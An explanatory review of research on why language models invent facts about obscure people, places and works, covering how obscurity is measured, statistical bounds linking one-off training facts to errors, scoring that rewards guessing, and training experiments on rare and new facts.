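# Entity obscurity and how often language models invent things

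## What counts as an invention and how obscurity is measured

When people use language models to look things up, some of the replies are fluent, specific and false. Researchers usually call such replies hallucinations. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific false statement given as fact, or a named thing that does not exist. It is a particular problem with subjects that few texts mention, such as minor researchers, small restaurants and rarely cited papers.

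Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of named people and things. They counted a model as recognizing a subject only when its reply contained a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess from the question. All 36 models recognized Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks. On average, only about four of the 36 recognized a gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for school-age mathematicians. The others declined to answer, gave only generalities or got the person wrong, all of which count as zero in the recognition score.

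### How a model can answer without a stored fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people and tracked what the models learned and when. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthdates, cities and employers occur and how often. Later they learned to link each name to its facts. Earlier research, which the paper summarizes, had worked out roughly where models store these links. The model first combines the pieces of a name into a single internal representation. Its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then work much like a lookup table with the name as the key. Attention layers, which carry information between positions, select the attribute that the sentence calls for, such as a birthplace.

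A language model always computes probabilities for the next word. It has no built-in step that returns an error, as a lookup table does when a key is missing. Even when the model retrieves no information about a name, general patterns in text make a date likely after "was born on". Zucchet and colleagues found that their models made overconfident predictions about people absent from the training text as soon as the models had learned anything about the people in it.

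Some kinds of error disappear as models train on more text. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post about a research paper of the same name, contrasts spelling with pets' birthdays. A model can spell an unfamiliar sentence correctly because spelling follows patterns, but it has to have seen a pet's birthday in training to know it. The paper (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this point into a lower bound on errors about rare facts and uses its first author as an example. Three chatbots, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles and years, all wrong. One model, asked for his birthday three times, gave three wrong dates, although it was told to answer only if it knew. None of the chatbots asked about the dissertation searched the web. They relied on recall from weights, which means answering from what training stored in the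 model. The alternative is retrieval, where the model receives documents or search results to answer from.

### Three events that studies often pool

The dissertation titles are false details about a real person. Other fabrications concern things that do not exist, and for these it matters who brought up the name. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) concludes that most papers on hallucination report a single error rate for all kinds of error, which makes it hard to tell these cases apart.

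The most familiar kind of invention is a false detail about a real but obscure entity. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 where the computer scientist Josef Kittler took his doctorate. It answered the University of Surrey, but the correct answer is Cambridge. It also credited *Choke*, a 1996 novel by Stuart Woods, to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known book with the same title. An evaluator needs a reliable record of the facts to catch such errors, and there may be none for a private person or a small business.

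A model can also describe a nonexistent thing when the user's prompt falsely assumes that it exists. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines pieces of real names into new ones such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", which sounds like an academic conference. Any description of it is a fabrication, so the evaluator only needs to check whether the model described it or abstained, meaning that it declined to answer or admitted that it did not know. Some studies call abstaining "refusal".

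Models also name nonexistent things that the user never mentioned. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 American neighborhoods, and 31.1% of the venues the models named matched no real local establishment. In an example from *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for ten book titles on social cognitive theory included *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior*, which the researchers could not find, though the model could have returned a shorter list.

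Some classifications treat invented entities separately from real ones. *HAD* (2025) separates a "fabricated entity" from a "fictional attribution", which is an invented claim about a real entity. *HalluLens* (2025) uses separate tasks for facts that the training text contains and for invented names, because an ideal model would answer every question about the facts and decline every question about the invented names. A single abstention score would mix correct refusals with mistaken ones.

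Researchers can also count inventions in different units: false details per question or per statement, descriptions of nonexistent things per query, and volunteered inventions per item named. The restaurant figure of 31.1% is a share of venues. If each restaurant independently had that chance of being invented, about 98% of replies listing ten restaurants would contain at least one invention. For long answers, Li and colleagues report both the average share of false statements per response and the share of responses with at least one false statement.

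### Exposure and its stand-ins

A fact or name is obscure to a model if it appeared rarely in the text the model trained on. How often entities appear is very uneven, and the many that each appear rarely are called the long tail. Sun and colleagues sorted about 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes. The top 767 titles accounted for a third of all votes, the next 4,113 for another third, and the remaining 99.94% of titles for the last third. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of one open model, and a small group that includes the United States and France appears far more often than the rest. A random sample from a catalogue will therefore consist almost entirely of obscure entities, while a sample of what people ask about may not, so the same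 model can have very different fabrication rates on the two.

The most direct way to measure a model's exposure to an entity is to count how often the entity appears in the training text. Most companies don't publish that text, so researchers use the few models whose makers do. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two models of the open OLMo family. Such a search matches strings of characters, so a count for the United States has to include variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." Some variants are ambiguous, such as "us", which is also a pronoun, so Mozafari and colleagues had another model screen these out.

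*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a name search can miscount an entity's mentions. It labels the mentions of each entity across English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. The Buffalo Bills football team, for example, also appears as "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team", and a search for the full name misses all of these. A search that adds the known variants and ignores capitalization also returns passages about other things with the same names. As such a search returned more passages, the share about the intended entity fell to as low as 27%, while using LMEnt's labels kept it above 97%. Shared names are a particular problem for private individuals, because a count for an unknown person with a common name may consist mostly of mentions of other people.

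Counts also treat all mentions alike, even though some carry no facts. Li and Shi tested people whose names appear in the long author lists of the GPT-5 system card and the DeepSeek-V3 technical report. Their average recognition scores were 0.09 and 0.10, slightly below the olympiad medalists at 0.12 and far below ordinary working researchers at 0.40. Being one of many names in a famous document added almost nothing to what a model could say about a person. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject of a question and its answer tracked a model's accuracy better than page views or counts of either one alone. Exposure to the fact therefore matters more for predicting fabrication than exposure to the name, which is what studies usually measure.

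When the training text is unavailable, researchers estimate an entity's exposure from a popularity proxy such as citations, reviews or, most often, Wikipedia page views. Across 2,000 entities, Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.76 between page views and exposure counted in training text, where 1 would mean identical order. Among the least exposed entities, the correlation was only 0.10. The overall correlation is inflated because the sample contains only the 200 most and 200 least exposed entities of each type. A measure that put every entity in the correct half but ordered each half at random would score 0.75. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training text.

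In a different sample, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, 0.34, between page views and the frequency of names in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Page views reflect readers' curiosity, but a model's exposure to a subject depends on what people wrote about it. A subject can also become popular after a model's training text ends, so Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at that date. Many of the most obscure people and businesses also have no Wikipedia article.

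Citation count is the usual proxy for how obscure a researcher is. Li and Shi found that citations and related indices explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition, while an earlier study by Li had put the share at about a third. In that earlier study, Li attributed the rest to whether the researcher's name is unusual, whether they made something with a distinctive name, and how much has been written about their subfield. A model often learns nothing about a researcher from a citation except a surname and a title.

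Review counts can measure the obscurity of restaurants and shops. Chen and colleagues use the number of Yelp reviews in a neighborhood alongside recorded visits, and the two can diverge. A busy diner whose regulars never post online is still obscure to a model. A neighborhood total also hides differences between restaurants.

Some studies combine several signals. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) merges seven, including page views, links, article length and the number of recorded facts, and weights each by how well it indicates that models will answer correctly. This is sensible for grading the difficulty of a question, but it would be circular as a test of whether popularity predicts correct answers.

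### Not knowing, and answering anyway

Exposure bears on whether a model knows something. Whether it answers when it does not know depends largely on how its developers trained it to respond and on what the prompt asks for. A rough formula keeps the two apart:

fabrication rate ≈ (share of questions the model cannot answer) × (share of those it answers anyway)

The relation is approximate because a guess can be right by luck, and a model can misstate a fact it has stored or decline to give it. Luck is negligible for a birthday, where a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries, but it matters more for an occupation or a nationality.

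Two hypothetical models are each asked one question about each of 100 obscure people, and each answers 10 correctly. Model A invents 80 answers and abstains on the other 10, while Model B invents 10 and abstains on 80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10 | 10 |
| Invented answers | 80 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy, out of all 100 questions | 10% | 10% |
| Fabrication rate, out of all 100 questions | 80% | 10% |
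| Fabrication rate, out of the 90 questions not answered correctly | 89% | 11% |
| Fabrication rate, out of the questions answered | 89% (80 of 90) | 50% (10 of 20) |

Both models lack the answer equally often, so a test that reports only accuracy would rank them equal, although Model A invents eight times as much as Model B. In the formula, the first factor is 0.9 for both models, and the second is 0.89 for Model A and 0.11 for Model B.

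Dividing by the questions not answered correctly raises both figures and leaves the eightfold ratio unchanged, but it alters how the rate responds to obscurity. If the same models, with the same tendency to answer without knowing, are asked about 100 famous people and know 90 of them, Model A invents about 9 answers. Its rate out of all questions drops from 80% to 9%, while its rate out of the questions it did not get right is still 89%. The second rate isolates the tendency to answer without knowing, so a study that uses it can miss the effect of obscurity completely. Dividing by the questions answered shrinks the gap between the two models from eightfold to less than twofold (89% against 50%), because it ignores the 80 questions Model B did not answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore requires that figure to be read together with coverage, the share of questions a model answers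 at all. Multiplying the two gives the rate out of all questions.

Real models can differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported similar accuracy for o4-mini (24%) and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%), but o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33%.

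Robertson and colleagues found a closer match in knowledge between two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each gave a description that fitted the subject in 38.80% of replies. Llama gave fabricated descriptions in 30.00% of all its replies and Gemma in 58.67%. The study's headline rate excludes abstentions, which raises these figures to 43.64% and 60.21%.

Published hallucination rates are therefore easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge, divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not get fully right. It reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5. Together, these figures mean that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions, not that four in five of its answers were false.

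## The statistical argument that rare facts force errors

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust its behavior (post-training). A theorem about pretraining relates the rate at which a model produces false statements to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. It builds on the older statistical problem of estimating from a sample how much the sample has missed.

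### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 200 people's birthdays appear only once. The monofact rate is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the total number of fact observations, so here it is 200/1,000, or 20%. Under the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, this rate is also the estimated probability that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday was not in the text. Statisticians call that probability the missing mass.

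If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a one-off, meaning that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. A 1,001st statement should have almost the same chance of giving a birthday that the first 1,000 don't include.

The monofact rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements cover 100 well-known people, the text gives birthdays for 300 people and two-thirds of them appear only once, but the monofact rate is still 20%.

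### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They treat the training text as documents drawn independently from a fixed source, each containing at most one "factoid", their word for a plausible piece of information that may be true or false. One of their examples is a sentence about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. They make these assumptions:

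- Every factoid in the training text is true.
- Far more factoids are false than true.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training text offers no pattern for inferring the missing ones. Every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, and none has a higher expected probability of turning up in future text than the others. A relaxed version lets an unseen factoid be up to *r* times as probable as the average one, at the price of a weaker bound.

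The theorem also depends on calibration, which is how well the probabilities a model assigns match how often the corresponding things are true or occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a model that generates text, Kalai and Vempala group all the factoids that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the factoids' average probability in the source. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

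With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chance of failure that the reader can choose,

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3F/(δH) − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here F and H are the numbers of true and false factoids, and n is the number of training documents.

In the birthday example, about 20% of future true statements will give birthdays that are missing from the training text. A model that only repeated its training text would never be wrong, but its miscalibration would be about 0.2, because seen birthdays would make up 100% of its output and only 80% of new text from the source. A calibrated model has to give unseen birthdays in at least about 20% of its output. Its training doesn't show which of these birthdays are correct, and for any one person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Of 1,000 statements it generates, about 200 would give unseen birthdays, and on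 average fewer than one of those would be right.

The last two terms of the formula can be large. At 99% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.006 for a million statements but about 0.2 for 1,000, which cancels the whole monofact rate in the example. For birthdays, the term for true and false factoids is 300/364, or 0.82, however large the sample. The original bound therefore guarantees nothing about birthdays at that confidence. It is more informative for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

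Kalai and Vempala also show that a much stronger bound of this kind is impossible. They construct a model that spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen factoids and the rest evenly over the seen ones. This model is very nearly calibrated, and its rate of false statements never exceeds the monofact rate.

Pretrained models should be roughly calibrated, because pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should not have such a gap. OpenAI found the pretrained version of GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because choosing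 among four options differs from generating facts. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the kind of miscalibration they define is computationally intractable to measure for many models.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The original theorem covers text that a model generates without a prompt and leaves out abstention. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added prompts and abstention by comparing generation with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

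They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice its misclassification rate on this test:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − miscalibration

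V is the number of valid statements. Miscalibration here is only the difference between the total probability above the threshold and the share of source text there.

The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of mistake. Suppose the model accepts a share *a* of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least *a* of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up a share *b* of the source text. If the model is calibrated, at least *b* of its output must be statements below the threshold. Very little of this output can be true, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false. The model therefore generates errors at a rate of at least about *a* + *b*. Its misclassification rate is half that sum, because true and false statements each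 make up half the test.

A model that accepts exactly the birthdays in its training text would reject the 20% of true statements that are missing from that text. Because half the test statements are true, it would misclassify 10% of the test. Doubling that gives the 20% figure in the original theorem.

For questions with arbitrary answers, Kalai and colleagues replace the monofact rate with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The term that came to 0.82 for birthdays shrinks to 2/364, about half a percentage point, but the sampling term is larger than before. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million, both at 99% confidence.

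Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove these errors. A model that imitates the text learns to abstain about as often as the text does, and that rate need not depend on what the model has stored.

The comparison with judging validity also covers errors unrelated to rarity. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot use the earlier pronoun that determines whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both continuations are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

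### Escaping the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining. They give the example of a program that never fabricates anything because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem doesn't rule out this program, because the program is badly calibrated and abstains on many questions whose answers are in its source text.

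Calibration in this sense means how closely a model's output matches its training text, which is different from how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. For example, a model could estimate that chance perfectly but abstain whenever it fell below 90%, which would make its output very different from the training text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training text. If facts are rare and nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, nearly all of this probability falls on false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. A miscalibrated model that innovates more than its source text would therefore fabricate more. The safe kind of miscalibration is to keep to statements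 the model has seen, which can include "I don't know".

Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass that needs fewer assumptions than Kalai and Vempala's and does not weaken as the training text grows. But the bound divides the missing mass by one more than the maximum number of facts, so in a world of at most 1,000 facts, a missing mass of 20% would guarantee only about 0.02% false statements, before subtracting anything for miscalibration. In a small experiment, they trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output absent from the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said was not a review. This is weak evidence about facts, because text can look like a review without being true.

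### Why scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to avoid these errors by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

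In a review of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its criteria suggest that an abstention may score below a fair reply containing fabrications. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

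The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At the 50% threshold, a blind guess at a birthday loses almost a full point on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, tested how ordinary scoring treats a simple method of reducing fabrication. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to each question agreed, and abstained if they did not. The method reduced wrong answers for all four models, but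 it also reduced correct ones, so it would look worse in a ranking by accuracy.

The same paper also compares o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the two OpenAI models with similar SimpleQA accuracy but very different rates of abstention. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it had been abstaining on some questions it could have guessed correctly.

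These results show that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not how much those scores have influenced the models that companies release. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions show that a developer can accept a lower score.

### What the monofact rate leaves open

The theorem bounds the error rate over everything a model generates. It does not give the probability that a model will invent a birthday for one particular person, or imply that models get one-off facts wrong. The 200 one-off birthdays in the example were in the training text, and the bound would still hold for a model that recalled all of them. They matter only because their number indicates how many other birthdays the text left out, and those are the ones the model would invent.

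The version with prompts also assumes that users' questions come in the same proportions as those in the training examples. Someone who mostly looks up obscure people will run into missing facts more often than the singleton rate suggests.

Outsiders can seldom count the monofacts in a commercial model's training data, so researchers have tested the theorem in simulations that control how often each fact appears. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applied the theorem to a practical problem by varying the monofact rate in scientific training data.

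They object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because true statements are rare, this assumption leaves almost no chance that a model will make a scientific discovery, meaning a statement that is both new and correct. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood it produces there. If the chance is 10%, it will make one for every nine falsehoods.

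Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer that postdated the model's knowledge. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, although the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A high monofact rate is therefore associated with more statements beyond the training data, and how many of those are false depends on how well the facts can be inferred. A person's name gives almost no clue to their birthday but often some clue to their nationality, so the theorem fits invented birthdays better than invented nationalities.

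Facts that appear more than once do not count toward the monofact rate, and the theorem gives no reason for a model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala apply this to academic references. Most papers are listed in several places, such as their authors' CVs and publication indexes, so the monofact rate for references should be low. Yet models were already notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited model capacity might be one cause.

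*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows how limited capacity could produce such errors. In its setting, a model sees every fact during training and only has to tell these facts from a much larger number of plausible false claims. To accept every fact and no more than a share ε of the false claims, the model needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. A model with five bits per fact must therefore accept at least 1 in 32 false claims. If birthdays behaved this way, it would accept about 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person.

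Letting a model abstain does not remove this problem. Guo and Li show that when a model estimates the probability that a claim is true, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence and some false claims exactly the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate those claims from the facts. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in pretrained models further trained on ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books.

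A model can accept fewer false claims by rejecting more true ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. If the model with five bits per fact accepts only half of the true facts, the share of false claims it must accept falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in 4,096.

Modern models have billions of parameters, but arbitrary facts must share them with everything else a model learns. Guo and Li argue that grammar and reasoning take precedence because they improve predictions across far more text. Xu and colleagues find that learning general rules competes with storing individual facts, but less so in larger models. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a single lower bound that combines errors in recalling facts the model has seen with errors in guessing those it has not.

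So limited memory can explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training text. But Guo and Li's analysis treats all facts alike, so it does not predict how quickly errors fall as a fact appears more often.

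## Training experiments that control how often a fact is seen

Obscure facts differ from well-known ones in other ways besides how often they appear. An obscure person may share a name with many others, or appear only on one badly written page. Tests of existing models can therefore show that errors are more common for rare facts, but not that rarity causes them. Researchers can isolate the effect of rarity by inventing facts, deciding how often each one appears in the training text, and training a model on that text. If two groups of invented people differ only in how often they appear in the training text, that must explain any difference in errors.

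Using invented facts also avoids the problem of counting how often real ones appear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that this is difficult even with full access to the training text. The paper's training facts include a made-up drug, Hoibalbali, that cures a made-up disease, Blue Striped Axzazari.

### Varying the share of one-off facts

The theorem in the previous section predicts more fabrication when more of the training facts appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They took real film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and copied some more often than others before drawing 10,000 for training. As the monofact rate (the share of training facts that appear only once) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated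 records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

A bigram model fabricates by splicing records together. After "science fiction" it may produce any year that followed that genre in training, whichever film it has just named. If a few records dominate the training text, there are fewer wrong continuations it can produce. Part of the trend may therefore come from how concentrated the data are, rather than from one-off facts themselves. An earlier version of the paper gives some reason to suspect this. When Miao and Kearns drew the numbers of copies from a bell curve instead of a highly skewed distribution, the link between monofacts and fabrication was much weaker. They also put invented statements into the prompt of Gemini, a Google model, and asked it for more. Fabrication rose with the monofact rate for the skewed distribution, but they found no relationship for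 the bell curve. But the bell curve only produced monofact rates between about 70% and 90%, which makes a trend harder to detect.

According to the theorem, a model can also fabricate less by being miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Counting 312 of 5,000 film records twice halved fabrication in some cases. The repetition made the model overconfident about those records, so it generated them more often and produced fewer doubtful combinations. Repeating every record had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves their proportions unchanged.

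Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (further trained) four small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut fabrication by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Most current chat models have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the 8–10% reduction is probably the better guide to them.

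The method has drawbacks. One setting that reduced fabrication by up to 38% needed about 1.5 times the usual computation, and a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The 40% reduction applies only to biographies that T5-small generated freely. When Miao and Kearns asked it to complete a fact about a named person, it was about as accurate as before the repetition began, whereas a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. The method therefore helps little when someone asks about a particular obscure person.

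### Errors about facts in the training text

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured how well models recall facts they saw in training, which the theorem does not cover. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject might be an album, the relation "track" and the object a song title. They trained models on these facts alone, then gave them a subject and a relation and checked whether the object they produced was in the database. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, so the number of passes equalled the number of times a model saw each fact.

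The smallest dataset held about 6.5 million facts, and the largest model had 1.6 billion parameters. After the longest training, up to 200 passes over the data, this model still fabricated about 5% of its answers about facts in its training data. Models needed at least 20 passes to approach the lowest fabrication rate possible for their size. With ten times as many facts, a model of the same size fabricated more after the same number of passes, because it had more unrelated facts to store.

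The 5% figure arose partly because Hron and colleagues had the model sample its answers at random from its own probabilities. When it always gave the most probable answer instead, the rate fell to about 1.5%. But many questions had several correct answers, such as a paper's authors, and the model produced fewer of them this way.

Every model fabricated at least half of its answers about facts left out of the training data. Long training eventually raised this share, even as it improved recall of the facts the model had seen. None of these models had learned to abstain, so the figures apply to models that always answer.

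### How many exposures storage takes

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birthdate, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A model cannot infer random attributes from one another, so its accuracy shows how much information it has stored. A birthdate drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to store, and all of a person's attributes together take roughly 50.

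Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about roughly four million of these people at 1,000 exposures each, or about two million at 100. Allen-Zhu and Li count every appearance of a fact as an exposure, whatever the wording, so one pass through a large web crawl might expose a model a million times to the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States.

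Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. However, few facts get 1,000 clean exposures. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much from 100 exposures per fact as they did without junk. Even 1,000 exposures amid the junk did not quite match 100 exposures without it. Starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this marker to the name of a reliable website, which a model can learn to associate with facts worth storing.

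### When models become overconfident about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues tracked small models during training on similar biographies. The models first learned which attributes were common, then stopped improving for a while before they began linking attributes to names. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The researchers suggest that a model needs several exposures to the same person before it can detect that attributes belong to individuals. The attention layers also learn to pick out the name during the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

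If a few people appear very often in the training data, the model learns how to recall facts sooner, and it can apply this to everyone else. After that, unequal exposure hurts, because the people who appear least often take the longest to learn. A model trained first on a small group and then on everyone equally therefore stored more facts than one trained on everyone equally throughout.

The models become overconfident about people absent from the training text only when the plateau ends. Until then, a model gives each possible birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. A birthplace picked this way would usually be wrong, but the probabilities are appropriate for a person the model has no information about. Even after the plateau, the model is less confident about absent people than about people it has trained on.

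### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Zucchet and colleagues then trained their finished models on facts about new people. Recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Further training on some of the original people did not cause this collapse. The result matters for commercial models because developers fine-tune them on example answers, some of which contain facts the models did not learn in pretraining.

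Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with real facts and Google's PaLM 2-S. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping training early, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, avoided almost all the harm from training on unknown facts.

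After 50 passes through the training data, the model had learned every example. Gekhman and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions on other questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. A version fine-tuned only on unknown facts got 55.8% of these right, compared with 98.4% for a version fine-tuned only on reliably known facts. In mixed training sets, removing the unknown facts prevented most of the decline in accuracy.

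In the first section's formula, this damage increases the share of questions a model cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the other factor, whether the model answers anyway. They proposed that a model fine-tuned on questions it could not already answer learns what the answers usually look like, and later gives answers of that kind whenever a question is unfamiliar.

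To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. They set up the data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions, the model became more likely to choose B or C as the questions became less familiar, but it still favored the correct letter on familiar ones. They then used trivia questions. A model fine-tuned on the correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its abstentions did not depend on whether it could answer the question.

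Training with rewards gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored zero, answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model abstained on them. This is direct evidence that scoring can teach models to guess, at least when developers use the score in training.

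In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later examined why learning new facts damages a model's existing knowledge. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, where accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data fell from 93% to 78%. They then taught the model invented facts about either realistic names or random strings of characters. Facts about realistic names damaged its existing knowledge, and using more names did more damage. Facts about random strings did almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model stores similar names in overlapping ways, so that learning where the fictional city of Bergadena is can cause an error about Milan. If the damage came from new facts using up memory, the kind of name should not matter.

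They reduced the drop from about 15 percentage points to 2 by penalizing the model for departing from its earlier predictions, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Their test covers only questions the model could answer before, so it does not test Kang and colleagues' explanation of what happens on questions the model could never answer.

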